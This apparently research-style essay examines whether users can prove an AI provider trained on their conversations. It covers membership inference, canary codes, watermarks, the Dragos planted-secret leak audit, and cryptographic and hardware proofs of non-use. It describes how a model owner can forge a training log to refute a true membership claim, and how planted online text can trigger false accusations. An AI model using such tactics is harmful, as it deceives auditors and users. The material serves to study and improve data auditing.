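Zhang and colleagues accept outside evidence if it comes from a test that uses random text planted in advance, or if a model reproduces a long passage of the original.

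### False alarms on closely related text

A test can also mistake a text for training data because the model trained on something similar. Rezaei and Liu showed this with image classifiers by searching for unseen images that closely resembled training images. One test had a false positive rate of about 0.003% on ordinary unseen images and roughly 5% on the lookalikes, an increase of more than 1,800 times. The increase varied widely between tests but was more than tenfold in most cases. Rezaei and Liu conclude that these tests can identify a group of similar examples that influenced the model, but cannot reliably determine which of them it trained on.

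They compare membership testing to matching bullets to guns. In studies where the right gun was always among the choices, examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time. When the right gun could be missing, the rate was 1.5%. A membership test can look misleadingly reliable in the same way if researchers never try it on text that closely resembles the training data but wasn't part of it.

Language models have the same problem. In an experiment by Banaei and colleagues, adding scientific papers to the training data made other papers, which the model had not trained on, about 4% more probable. The added papers themselves gained only about another 2%. A tester who compared a mathematician's draft with unrelated text might therefore detect that the model had trained on other mathematics. For example, a test might flag Andreas Thom's conversations about group theory because the model had learned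 from his published papers.

One response is to count near neighbours as members too, since the model learned from something very similar. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) finds that the tests remain unreliable even under this looser definition. Someone can plant text online that causes a test to flag a document when neither the document nor anything close to it was in the training data. An author could use this to support a baseless lawsuit.

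### What a positive result is worth

False alarms matter most when few of the tested texts were in the training data. Suppose a provider trained on 100 of 1,000 drafts, and a test has a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags 5 of the 100 drafts the provider used and 9 of the 900 it did not. Only 5 of the 14 flagged drafts, or 36%, were in the training data.

Now suppose that the tester measured the 1% false positive rate on unrelated text, and that the true rate is 4% for drafts this close to published work. The test then flags 36 unused drafts as well as the 5 used ones, so the probability that a flagged draft was in the training data falls to 12%, barely above the 10% the tester started with. The likelihood ratio drops from 5 to 1.25.

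| Share of drafts the provider used | Probability that a flagged draft was used, at 1% false positives | At 4% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 36% | 12% |
| 50% | 83% | 56% |

A negative result is even weaker evidence. With a 1% false positive rate, the test would fail to flag 95 of the 100 used drafts and 891 of the 900 unused ones, so a draft that passed would still have a 9.6% chance of having been in the training data. The test could therefore neither prove misuse nor clear a provider.

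### How a model's owner can refute a claim

Even when a test correctly identifies a text as training data, the model's owner may be able to produce plausible evidence against the result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to do this with a forged training log.

A model learns in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. For each batch containing the disputed example, the model's owner searches the rest of the data for a substitute batch that would change the weights in almost the same way. The owner then lists the substitutes in the training log in place of the real batches. Anyone who repeats the logged steps will get nearly the same weights at each one, so the false log passes inspection.

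This worked for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It failed for outliers, because no combination of other examples had the same effect on the model. An original research draft might be an outlier, which would make it harder for a company to deny training on it than on a routine email. But Kong and colleagues tested small image classifiers, so it is unclear how their method would perform on a large language model.

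The forged log shows that the final weights could have come from training data that did not include the example. This does not prove that the owner left the example out, but it may be enough to create reasonable doubt.

### Testing a collection instead of one text

Dataset inference, a method proposed by Maini and colleagues, combines weak evidence from many texts. It compares a set of suspect texts with a set known not to be in the model's training data. If the suspect texts score as more familiar on average, by more than chance would explain, the tester concludes that the model was trained on at least some of them.

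In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It took 14 pairs when the reference was a separate model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier published version of the model. A researcher with hundreds of conversations might have enough text, but they would also need a suitable reference model and similar texts that the provider never received.

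Adding more texts does not correct a comparison between mismatched sets. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with StackExchange posts, and the model had been trained on neither, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found significant false positive rates even when the two sets contained different posts from the same kind of blog, because the posts covered different topics. The paper proposes having a model write the comparison texts.

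*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested that method and two others on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. The original form of dataset inference did best with closely matched comparison texts, getting 28 of 32 results right in one set of trials, but it gave false alarms when the texts differed. The version with synthetic comparison texts did not work well on small collections because it had too little data. The paper concludes that statistical tests cannot yet replace open records of where training data came from.

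Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reply most directly to Zhang and colleagues in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*. They accept that no one can prove a model was trained on a single given text, and instead limit the expected share of false accusations in a list of flagged texts. Their method ranks each suspect text against texts known not to be in the training data. If a suspect text looks more familiar to the model than all 99 known non-members, it gets a p-value of 1/100. A standard statistical procedure then determines how many texts the tester can flag while keeping the expected share of mistakes below a chosen limit.

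In a trial on WikiMIA with a limit of 5%, the share of mistakes was 4.94%. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that the known non-members come from the same distribution as the suspect texts, which Zhang and colleagues say an outsider cannot ensure. WikiMIA does not test this assumption well because all its non-members are recent, so the trial included no old articles that the model had not seen.

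### Why conversations are harder to detect than books

A popular book may appear in the training data many times, in copies and long quotations, but a private conversation might appear only once. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into training data, some of them repeatedly, and found that the repeated papers were easier to detect. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times.

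Later training also weakens the trace. Documents the model saw early in the experiment had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of that stage. The further training that turned the model into an assistant reduced the remaining average effect by only 11%.

A provider may also rewrite a conversation before training on it, in which case the tester would be looking for the wrong text. Even a change of format reduced the effect to about a third when Banaei and colleagues trained the model on the source code of scientific papers and tested it on text from the PDFs. A conversation turned into a practice problem could differ far more from the original.

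Reinforcement learning also makes a user's text harder to detect, because it rewards the model for its own answers and doesn't train it to reproduce the text. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) tested this by including 64 known problems among 640 used for reinforcement learning. This improved the accuracy of membership tests far less than ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions did, because the reward didn't depend on the wording of the reference solution. Some methods, such as that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, learn from a user's correction without training the model to predict the correction.

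Reinforcement learning may leave other traces. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a model's answers to a problem become more alike after it has been trained on that problem. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also looks for changes in how a model responds to a prompt, but its method requires access to the model's internals. To test whether a conversation was used in this kind of training, a researcher would have to know roughly what prompt the provider had made from it.

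Most of these tests require the probability of every token in the disputed text, but an ordinary chatbot user sees only the replies. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) presents a test that checks for a collection of texts using only the model's output. It was tried on small open models. For one model, false alarms were most common on old books, whose distinctive style can make a model seem familiar with a text it has not seen.

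In some disputes, outsiders cannot test the model. OpenAI used an unreleased internal model for its Navier–Stokes result, so Tristan Buckmaster could not have run any of these tests on it. Testing a public model instead would not settle the dispute, because the two models may have been trained on different data.

### Learning an idea without remembering the words

A model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. Those 713 texts had measurably changed the model, but the researchers could not get it to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability. Even for the easiest text, they estimated that it would take more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

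Conversations can also influence a model too indirectly for a membership test to detect. For example, WildChat conversations helped to improve the model that Peng and colleagues trained with a reward model, but a perfect membership test would correctly show that the conversations were not in that model's training data.

Suppose a provider turns the chemist's conversation about adding salt before heating into a practice problem, and a later model becomes slightly more likely to suggest that step. The chemist's original message might be no more predictable to the later model than to the earlier one. The chemist could ask many versions of the question and count how often the model suggests adding salt, but a high count would not show whether the model learned this from the conversation, learned it from a published paper or worked it out.

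## Planting marked text and looking for it later

A researcher can plant a computer-generated random string, called a canary, in a conversation and later test whether a new model was trained on it. The model could not have worked out the string or found it in a published paper. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, compare the method to the fictitious streets that mapmakers add to catch copiers. A language model blends a vast number of texts, so a canary seldom reappears as plainly as a street on a map. But because the string is random, the researcher can calculate how often the test would give a false alarm, which is not possible with ordinary membership tests.

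### How a random draw limits false alarms

Suppose a computer draws 1,000 strings from the same distribution and picks one at random. The researcher sends that one to the provider and holds back the other 999. When a new model appears, the researcher measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model did not train on the sent string, nothing sets that string apart from the rest, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first and a 1 in 100 chance of being in the top ten. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule:

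false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

Here *N* is the number of strings. If the sent string ranks among the top *k*, the researcher concludes that the model trained on it.

The researcher doesn't need to know what else is in the training data or to retrain the model. Some strings may be unusually easy for the model to predict, but only one can rank first, and the computer had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that one to send.

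The rule holds only if training on the conversation is the only way the choice of string can affect the model. A meaningless string usually meets this condition because nobody has a reason to repeat it. A researcher who also saves the string in a public code repository breaks the condition, since the model could learn it from there.

A provider could fairly ask whether the researcher chose the string before running the test, since someone who ranked 1,000 strings first and then claimed to have sent the top one would appear to prove training every time. To rule this out, the researcher can deposit the list, the choice and the test plan with a lawyer or an archive before sending anything. The plan should also name the models to be tested, because over 20 models, the chance that the sent string ranks first at least once by luck could reach 2%.

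A low false positive rate makes a positive result much more convincing. In the earlier example, a positive result from a membership test raised the probability of use from 10% to only 36%. A positive result from a canary test with the same 5% detection rate but a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise it from 10% to 85%.

### Asking for a code when the model hides its probabilities

A chatbot user who sees only the replies can tie a random six-digit code to a question that nobody else would ask. For example, a chemist might mention in a conversation that the sample log at the invented Brennick Marsh field station has the reference number 407318. Months later, the chemist asks a new model for the reference number of the Brennick Marsh sample log. If a computer drew the code at random, a model that has never received it has a one in a million chance of guessing it on a single try, even if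 the model produces some numbers more often than others.

Each extra guess raises the risk of a false alarm. If the chemist plants 100 codes and asks each question once, the chance that any code is matched by luck is about 1 in 10,000. If the chemist asks each question 100 times, that chance could rise to 1 in 100.

A model may recognise a code that it has learned too weakly to recite. To test for this, the chemist can offer the model ten codes in random order, one planted and nine unused. Over 100 such questions, a model that has not learned any of the codes should pick correctly about 10 times, and has only about a 0.2% chance of picking correctly 20 or more times. This test sends the codes to the provider again, so the chemist should run it from an account whose conversations the provider does not train on, and should not use the same codes in a later test.

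### An audit with three sets of codes

A larger audit could also test whether opting out works. Suppose researchers write 900 unique questions, give each a random code, and randomly divide them into three sets of 300. They send one set from consumer accounts that allow training, send another from accounts that opted out before their first message, and never send the third.

The conversations should be as similar as possible in length, subject, date and product. The researchers should spread them over many accounts, in case the provider skips a few. They must not rate any replies, because a rating can override an opt-out.

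When a new model appears, someone who doesn't know which set each question belongs to asks all 900 from new accounts. They turn off memory and web search, since either could supply a code that isn't in the model's weights.

| Accounts that allow training | Opted-out accounts | Never sent | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some codes recalled | None | None | The provider trained on conversations from accounts that allowed it |
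| Some | Some | None | Opted-out conversations also entered training, or the codes leaked another way |
| None | Some | None | The researchers mixed up the accounts, or the opted-out codes leaked |
| Some or none | Some or none | Some | The audit is faulty, for example because someone published the list |
| None | None | None | Either no training use, or training use that the questions could not detect |

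Suppose the model recalls 12 codes from accounts that allow training and none from opted-out accounts. If opting out made no difference, the chance that all 12 would come from accounts that allow training is less than 1 in 4,000, so the setting almost certainly has some effect, but it may not work perfectly. The 12 codes are 4% of those planted in accounts that allow training. If the provider had also trained on a quarter of the opted-out conversations, the researchers would expect to recover about three of those codes, but there is about a 5% chance they would recover none.

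Even one code reproduced from an opted-out account would be serious evidence. If the researchers ask each question once, lucky guesses would match a code from those accounts in only about 3 out of 10,000 audits. After a match, the researchers would still need to check that the account's training setting had stayed off and that the code appeared nowhere else.

If the model recites none of the codes, the audit proves much less. Suppose each code appears in one conversation, the provider trains on a random 5% of the conversations from accounts that allow it, and the model can recite 1% of the codes it trained on. The provider would have trained on about 15 of the 300 conversations, but the audit would have only a 14% chance of recovering any code. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the provider trains on such conversations should lower that estimate only to about 46% if the audit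 recovers none.

### How much repetition a model needs

Meeus and colleagues measured how often a planted text has to appear before a test can detect it. They worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens. They used another model to generate unique "trap" passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens. They inserted one trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books, repeating it up to 1,000 times within the book, and kept similar passages out of the training data for comparison.

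No existing test could detect the short and medium-length traps after 100 repetitions. The 100-token traps became detectable at 1,000 repetitions, with an AUC of 0.748, where 0.5 is random guessing. The model trained on each trapped book twice, so those traps appeared 2,000 times in training. Among the long, heavily repeated traps, surprising passages were easier to detect than predictable ones, with an AUC of 0.8 compared with about 0.65.

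A thousand copies of a 100-token trap are about as long as an average book in the collection. A publisher could hide that much text across a large website, but a mathematician could hardly hide it in a conversation about a proof.

A larger model may need far fewer copies. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, for hashes (random-looking strings computed from files) that already appeared in its training data from StackExchange. They compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings, and reliably detected hashes that occurred at least 90 times. This method can detect a hash even when the model might not be able to reproduce it.

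Researchers could plausibly send 90 conversations that mention the same code. But if the provider trains on only 5% of eligible conversations, they would have to send about 1,800 to get 90 into training. It would therefore make sense to plant a few codes many times each instead of hundreds of codes once each. Even with only ten codes, it would be convincing if the model produced one, because that is so unlikely to happen by chance.

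Wei and colleagues also trained their own models to find out what makes a mark detectable. Marking more documents with the same string helped, but going beyond 200 added little. Longer strings worked better because the model's average loss on them varied less by chance. Marks became harder to detect as the training dataset grew, but remained easy to detect if the model grew with it.

These experiments tested pretraining, but providers often use conversations in later stages. A mark introduced in those stages should be easier to detect, because they may use much less data and less training follows that could erase the mark. Reinforcement learning could make a mark harder to detect, because learning an irrelevant code would not increase the model's reward.

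### Marks hidden in the writing itself

Wei and colleagues also marked text by replacing ordinary letters with characters from other alphabets that look identical on screen. Readers can't see the change, but the model receives different tokens. In the stronger version, a secret random key determines which letters to replace in each word, and the author later compares the model's loss on text marked with that key to its loss on text marked with unused keys. This worked about as well as adding a random string of 20 characters.

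A researcher could use software to mark every draft this way before uploading it. The marks would disappear if the provider converted unusual characters to standard ones, and they could break program code. They also weaken one another if many authors use the method, because the model becomes familiar with altered spellings in general, a problem that random strings did not have.

Another kind of watermark affects the choice of words. A secret key divides a model's tokens (words and parts of words) into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green tokens as it writes. Zhang and colleagues describe a short passage that would contain about 9 green tokens if a person had written it but contains 28, which would happen by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion. A second model trained on such text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens. Researchers have detected this preference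 when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

Five percent of the training data is a small share for a company checking whether a competitor trained on its model's output, but it is far more than one user's conversations would make up at a large provider. The user would also need to have their drafts written by a model that watermarks its output.

### When a model reproduces a long passage

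Verbatim extraction means getting a model to reproduce a passage from its training data. It requires no planted text, so a researcher can try it on drafts they sent years ago. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a form of ranking test, in which the model has picked the real passage out of all the plausible continuations of a prompt. If those continuations are about equally likely, then roughly:

false positive rate ≤ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

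If there are a billion plausible continuations, a model that never trained on the passage has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing it in 1,000 prompts. In practice nobody can count the continuations, so researchers rely on rules of thumb. The passage should be long, perhaps 50 tokens, and hard to predict. The prompt should be short and should not reveal the answer. Completing a *New York Times* article in the newspaper's own words is evidence that ChatGPT trained on it, whereas continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence that a model trained on any particular text.

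A model could correctly continue a proof from a user's draft without having trained on it, because the logic may leave few ways to continue. Reproducing an odd choice of notation, a joke in the margin or an uncorrected mistake would be better evidence of training. The draft must also have stayed private, or the model could have learned the passage from a published copy.

Extraction rarely succeeds with text that appeared only a few times in a model's training data, as the failed attempts by Hayes and colleagues suggest. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a provider did not train on the text.

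### What HD Moore's two million prompts tested

The largest recent test with planted secrets looked for leaks rather than training. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, reported that his team had found three breached AI providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings. The team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Each prompt contained unique web links and working login credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service.

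The researchers then watched for anyone who opened a link or tried a key. This would mean that a person or a program had obtained the prompt, and one prompt was enough to produce a hit. They did not test whether a later model could recite the secrets, which would require far more repetition because the model has to memorise the text.

The three breached providers host AI models, and none of them knew about the breach until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, in late October, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods and tested some of the stolen keys within hours. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had been marked for zero data retention. Zero data retention means the provider promises not to store a request, but an intruder can still copy it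 as it arrives.

Other leaks required no break-in. Some marketplaces pass each request to whichever reseller offers the lowest price, and a reseller can read and keep prompts by turning on logging. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. *Des secrets confiés à des IA exploités par des inconnus* (Adrien, 2026) describes a link that someone in China first opened 24 days after the researchers sent it, and that several devices then opened.

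Software can open a link automatically, so a visit does not prove that a person read the prompt. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including some marked for zero data retention, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says it has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed, and that it found no sign of prompts or replies reaching third parties. Dragos also recorded large US providers fetching links after a request. A visit within seconds could be an automated safety check, but a first visit weeks later shows that somebody had kept the link.

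The results led to changes at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies. Its report *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that OpenRouter had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (access points to particular models), some as a precaution. OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the method to run such checks continually.

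A researcher could plant a link in a draft to find out whether anyone opens it, but a careful reader could take the idea without clicking it. Moore's results also suggest another possible explanation in a dispute over unpublished work. A third party could have obtained the draft through a reseller or a breached host, even if the model's developer had kept every promise.

### How planted text can fail

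Filters may remove a canary before training. A provider that masks phone numbers and other personal details may also mask a six-digit code, especially if the conversation calls it a password or an account number. An invented name is less conspicuous, and one made of two words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 has a million possible combinations, as many as a six-digit code.

Filters for duplicate text are a harder problem, because they remove the repetition that makes a canary detectable. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, in which a writer plants slightly different versions of one passage and later tests the model on the original. Researchers could likewise put the same code in many differently worded conversations. A quality filter might still discard conversations that contained little besides the code, so the researchers would need to put it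 in work that a provider would want to train on.

Researchers can also miss training use because of the long delay between a conversation and the models it might affect, so they should repeat the questions with each new model. They cannot question models that the provider uses only internally. Even a released model may decline to answer because its developer trained it not to repeat details that look private.

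Rewriting would defeat most planted codes. A model that turned the chemist's conversation into a practice problem would probably drop the Brennick Marsh reference number and keep the chemistry. The chemist could instead plant a detail in the chemistry itself, for example by saying that an invented catalyst works best at 83°C, a temperature picked at random from 100 possibilities. That detail might survive rewriting, and a later model that hadn't been trained on it would have only a 1% chance of guessing it.

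This does not work for a real discovery, because the chemist did not choose it at random. Adding the salt before heating is the only method that works, so a capable model might rank it first among 1,000 without having trained on the chemist's conversation.

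## How a provider could prove what it did not use

Proving that a model was not trained on a conversation is harder than proving that it was, because the provider has to account for everything the model learned from instead of pointing to one conversation in the training data. The people it needs to convince also cannot see any of that data. Studying the finished model would not show which data was used, because different datasets can produce the same model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows this and argues that outsiders need to examine the training process.

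Some methods let outsiders check that process, and others prevent the provider from ever having a readable copy of a conversation, but all of them still require some trust.

### Dates and training records

Dates are the easiest evidence to provide, and they can rule out any conversation newer than the training data. Outsiders have to trust those dates unless the provider recorded them publicly at the time. The provider could publish a hash of the weights, a short string computed from the file, on the day training ended. An inspector could later recompute the hash to confirm that the weights had not changed. The provider would also have to show that this model, and not a newer one, produced the disputed result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output.

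Dates do not help with older conversations, and providers publish little else about their data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. OpenAI had said that two of its models trained partly on information that users "provide or generate", without specifying which conversations it used or when it collected them.

### Committing to a dataset

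A provider can also commit to its dataset before anyone complains. It computes a hash of every record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It then publishes this last hash, called the root. Changing one character of one record would change the root, so the provider cannot quietly edit the dataset afterwards.

This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. To prove that a record is in it, the provider reveals the record's hash and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the number of neighbouring hashes as log₂ *n* for *n* records, which is about 30 for a billion records.

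If the provider sorts the hashes first, it can also prove that a record is absent. Suppose eight records have the hashes 05, 12, 23, 31, 47, 58, 66 and 90, and a chemist's draft has the hash 40. The provider reveals 31 and 47, and their paths to the root show that they are fourth and fifth in the list. A hash of 40 would have to fall between them, so the draft is not in the list. For a billion records, the proof needs two paths of about 30 hashes each, or about 2 kilobytes if each hash is 32 bytes. It doesn't reveal anyone else's text.

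The proof fails if the list is not sorted, because the provider could have put the draft's hash somewhere else in it. An inspector could check the order of all one billion hashes, about 32 gigabytes of data, without reading any conversations.

A provider that knows in advance which text an auditor will ask about can prepare a dataset without it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several published schemes for certifying models and found that most either did not specify when the provider learns what the auditor will test or relied on the provider's data or model without verifying it.

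A commitment can also protect users who have deleted their data. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the provider keeps a committed list of deleted records. With each model update, it proves that it has not added any of them back.

But a hash only identifies an exact copy. If the provider removed the chemist's name or corrected a comma before training, the draft would have a different hash, and the proof that the original was absent would be true but useless. Hashing every sentence separately would catch light editing, but not a practice problem that a model wrote from the draft. To catch that, an auditor would need to search the committed data for similar ideas. The ZkAudit system might allow this without exposing the data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the provider first commits to its data and weights, and auditors can later ask for the result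 of any computation on them. The search would still have to recognise the chemist's idea in different words.

The provider could also have used a second dataset that it never committed to. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains first on data it collected privately and then on the data it declares. To rule this out, the provider has to show that it trained the model only on the declared data.

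### Linking the data to the model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way for a provider to prove what it did not train on. The provider gives a trusted verifier its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The provider must also have used a hash of the dataset to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing any record would change both, so the provider cannot make up a different dataset afterwards. Choi and colleagues say this rules out the kind of forged training log that Kong and colleagues produced.

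The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. Models predict a text unusually well immediately after training on it, and this advantage fades. The verifier measures it as

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on this text

If the records are accurate, the model should usually show the strongest memorisation of each portion of the data at the first checkpoint after training on it. The verifier also looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints. It then repeats the training for any suspicious portions and a few chosen at random, and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.

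Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Their tests caught a record made by joining two different training runs, another that contained invented checkpoints, and a provider that had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used. When the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one portion of the data, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the training confirmed that something was wrong. Not counting any repeated training, the new tests need 1.3% as much computing as the original training if the verifier samples 1% of the data.

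The method's weakness is that it can miss small additions to the training data. The memorisation test cannot find secret data because the verifier doesn't know what to look for, so the verifier has to repeat the right portion of training. Suppose a provider divides training into 1,000 portions and hides some conversations in one of them. If the change in the weights looks normal and the verifier repeats 20 portions at random, there is a 2% chance of picking the right one. Even then, a single conversation might change the weights less than ordinary variation between computers does. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, and the same problem would apply to one user's drafts. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, the stage where OpenAI's own diagram places users' feedback, because the data is not known in advance.

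Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, aim to address hidden additions by recording every update as it happens. Their system signs a record of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, and links it to the previous record. It also repeats randomly chosen updates to check them. A verifier can then ask whether a given piece of text was used. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory by at most 11% in the largest run.

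That would be close to what a researcher needs, but the full set of checks requires access to both the model and its data. Liu and Sharma's system certifies less when only the weights are public, and nothing when outsiders can use the model only through an API, as with the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so an inspector with inside access would have to run the checks. The fast version also assumes that the provider cannot tamper with a disguised program that runs on the provider's own computers and signs the records.

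A zero-knowledge proof would need less trust because it can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but it is much slower. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call a proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. They instead prove how well a finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses. For the operations they tested, this took about two minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, but it does not show where the model's training data came from. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a model is tied to an approved dataset without proving every training step. That may be enough for a hospital checking that the right records were used, but the chemist needs proof that the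 model was not trained on any other data.

Some providers might prefer to prove that a conversation had little effect on the model, rather than that they did not use it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that a provider limited how much each example could change the model and added random noise, a method known as differential privacy. If the limit applied to single messages, a researcher who had sent hundreds would get weaker protection than someone who had sent one.

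Another proposal is for the provider to account for all the computing its chips do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware that would record how much computing each chip had done. If the provider could explain all of it, no capacity would be left for a secret training run. This method could detect the training of a large hidden model, but training on a few thousand conversations takes comparatively little computing and could fit within a small gap in the records. If just 1% of the computing in a 100-day run were unexplained, the provider could have used the entire cluster for a day.

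### Retraining without the conversation

None of these records shows whether a conversation helped the model solve a problem. To find out, the provider could train a second model without the conversation and compare the two. But everyone else would have to trust the provider or an inspector to remove the right material, including anything derived from the conversation.

Repeating an entire training run is expensive. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government checking every model this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The provider can spend less by restarting from the last checkpoint before the conversation entered training. If the conversation entered in a final stage that accounted for 1% of the original cost, each repeat would cost about 1% as much as a full run.

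The two models would differ slightly even if the conversation had no effect, because two training runs never produce exactly the same weights. The provider therefore has to compare how often each model finds a proof. Suppose the original model finds one in 30% of attempts and the retrained model in 25%. The provider would need about 1,250 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the conversation had doubled the success rate from 25% to 50%, fewer than 60 attempts with each would be enough.

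This might be affordable for the non-sofic group that Andreas Thom asked about. OpenAI's ten August results averaged about $200 each in computing, so 2,500 attempts would cost $500,000, plus the retraining. It would be far too expensive for Navier–Stokes, where one attempt cost millions.

### Preventing the provider from reading conversations

A provider has much less to prove if it never receives a conversation it can read. Ordinary encryption does not achieve this because it protects a prompt only during transmission and storage, and the prompt becomes readable in memory when the model processes it (Kerner, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026).

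Confidential computing protects the prompt during processing as well. The model runs in a sealed part of the computer that the operators are not supposed to be able to inspect. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program is running there. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how a user's device can check this statement before sending anything. Auditors can compare the program with published source code and use public logs to find out later what was running on a given day.

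Apple applied this design to consumer AI in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, and the phone sends requests only to servers running published versions. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it and to prevent its staff from reading it. Meta and Google announced similar systems in 2025.

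*confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes one example, a journal app from a small company, sol pbc. The app checks signed evidence from AMD's processor and NVIDIA's graphics chip, along with a record of the software that the machine started, and sends nothing if any check fails. The expected values are in the app's open-source code, so the company can't change them without releasing a new version that everyone can see.

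Larger AI companies are beginning to offer this to businesses, but a mathematician with a personal account can't get it from them yet. Cohere says that neither it nor its cloud providers can read customers' data in its Model Vault, and it plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm it does not log or export anything. OpenAI introduced a service called Private Inference in September 2026 and announced on November 25 that it was testing the service with a small group of business customers, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026).

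Users of such a service still have to trust the chip makers and whoever reviewed the program. An attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. A program that copied every prompt to storage could produce a valid attestation, as could one that discarded the prompt and exported only a topic label for aggregate analysis. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a substantial gap between commercial attestation and a system that could resist a government with physical access to the machines. Providers may have such access to their own servers. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that this kind of hardware does not make AI compatible with secure messaging, which relies on the mathematics of encryption.

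Miller reports that Phala, which offers only attested private inference, was apparently among the three providers OpenRouter disconnected after HD Moore's tests. This does not show that the hardware failed, because a prompt can also leak from a reseller before it reaches the protected machine, or from a flawed program inside it. Users therefore need to know that the whole path is protected.

Zero data retention is easier to buy, but customers have a harder time checking it and have to trust the provider's promise. Moore's tests gave some reason to doubt that promise. Attested hardware could make the promise easier to verify, because auditors could see whether the program stores anything.

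The most complete protection is to download an open-weight model and run it on one's own computer. The model's developer then never receives the conversations. The user has to trust the software that runs the model, but can test it by disconnecting the computer from the internet. But many researchers don't have suitable hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models. jer and extro prefer local processing for their journal app but offer the cloud service because some customers' computers are too old.

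### Inspectors inside the company

An independent inspector could examine records that a provider would never publish. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour, safety or internal workings of AI models.

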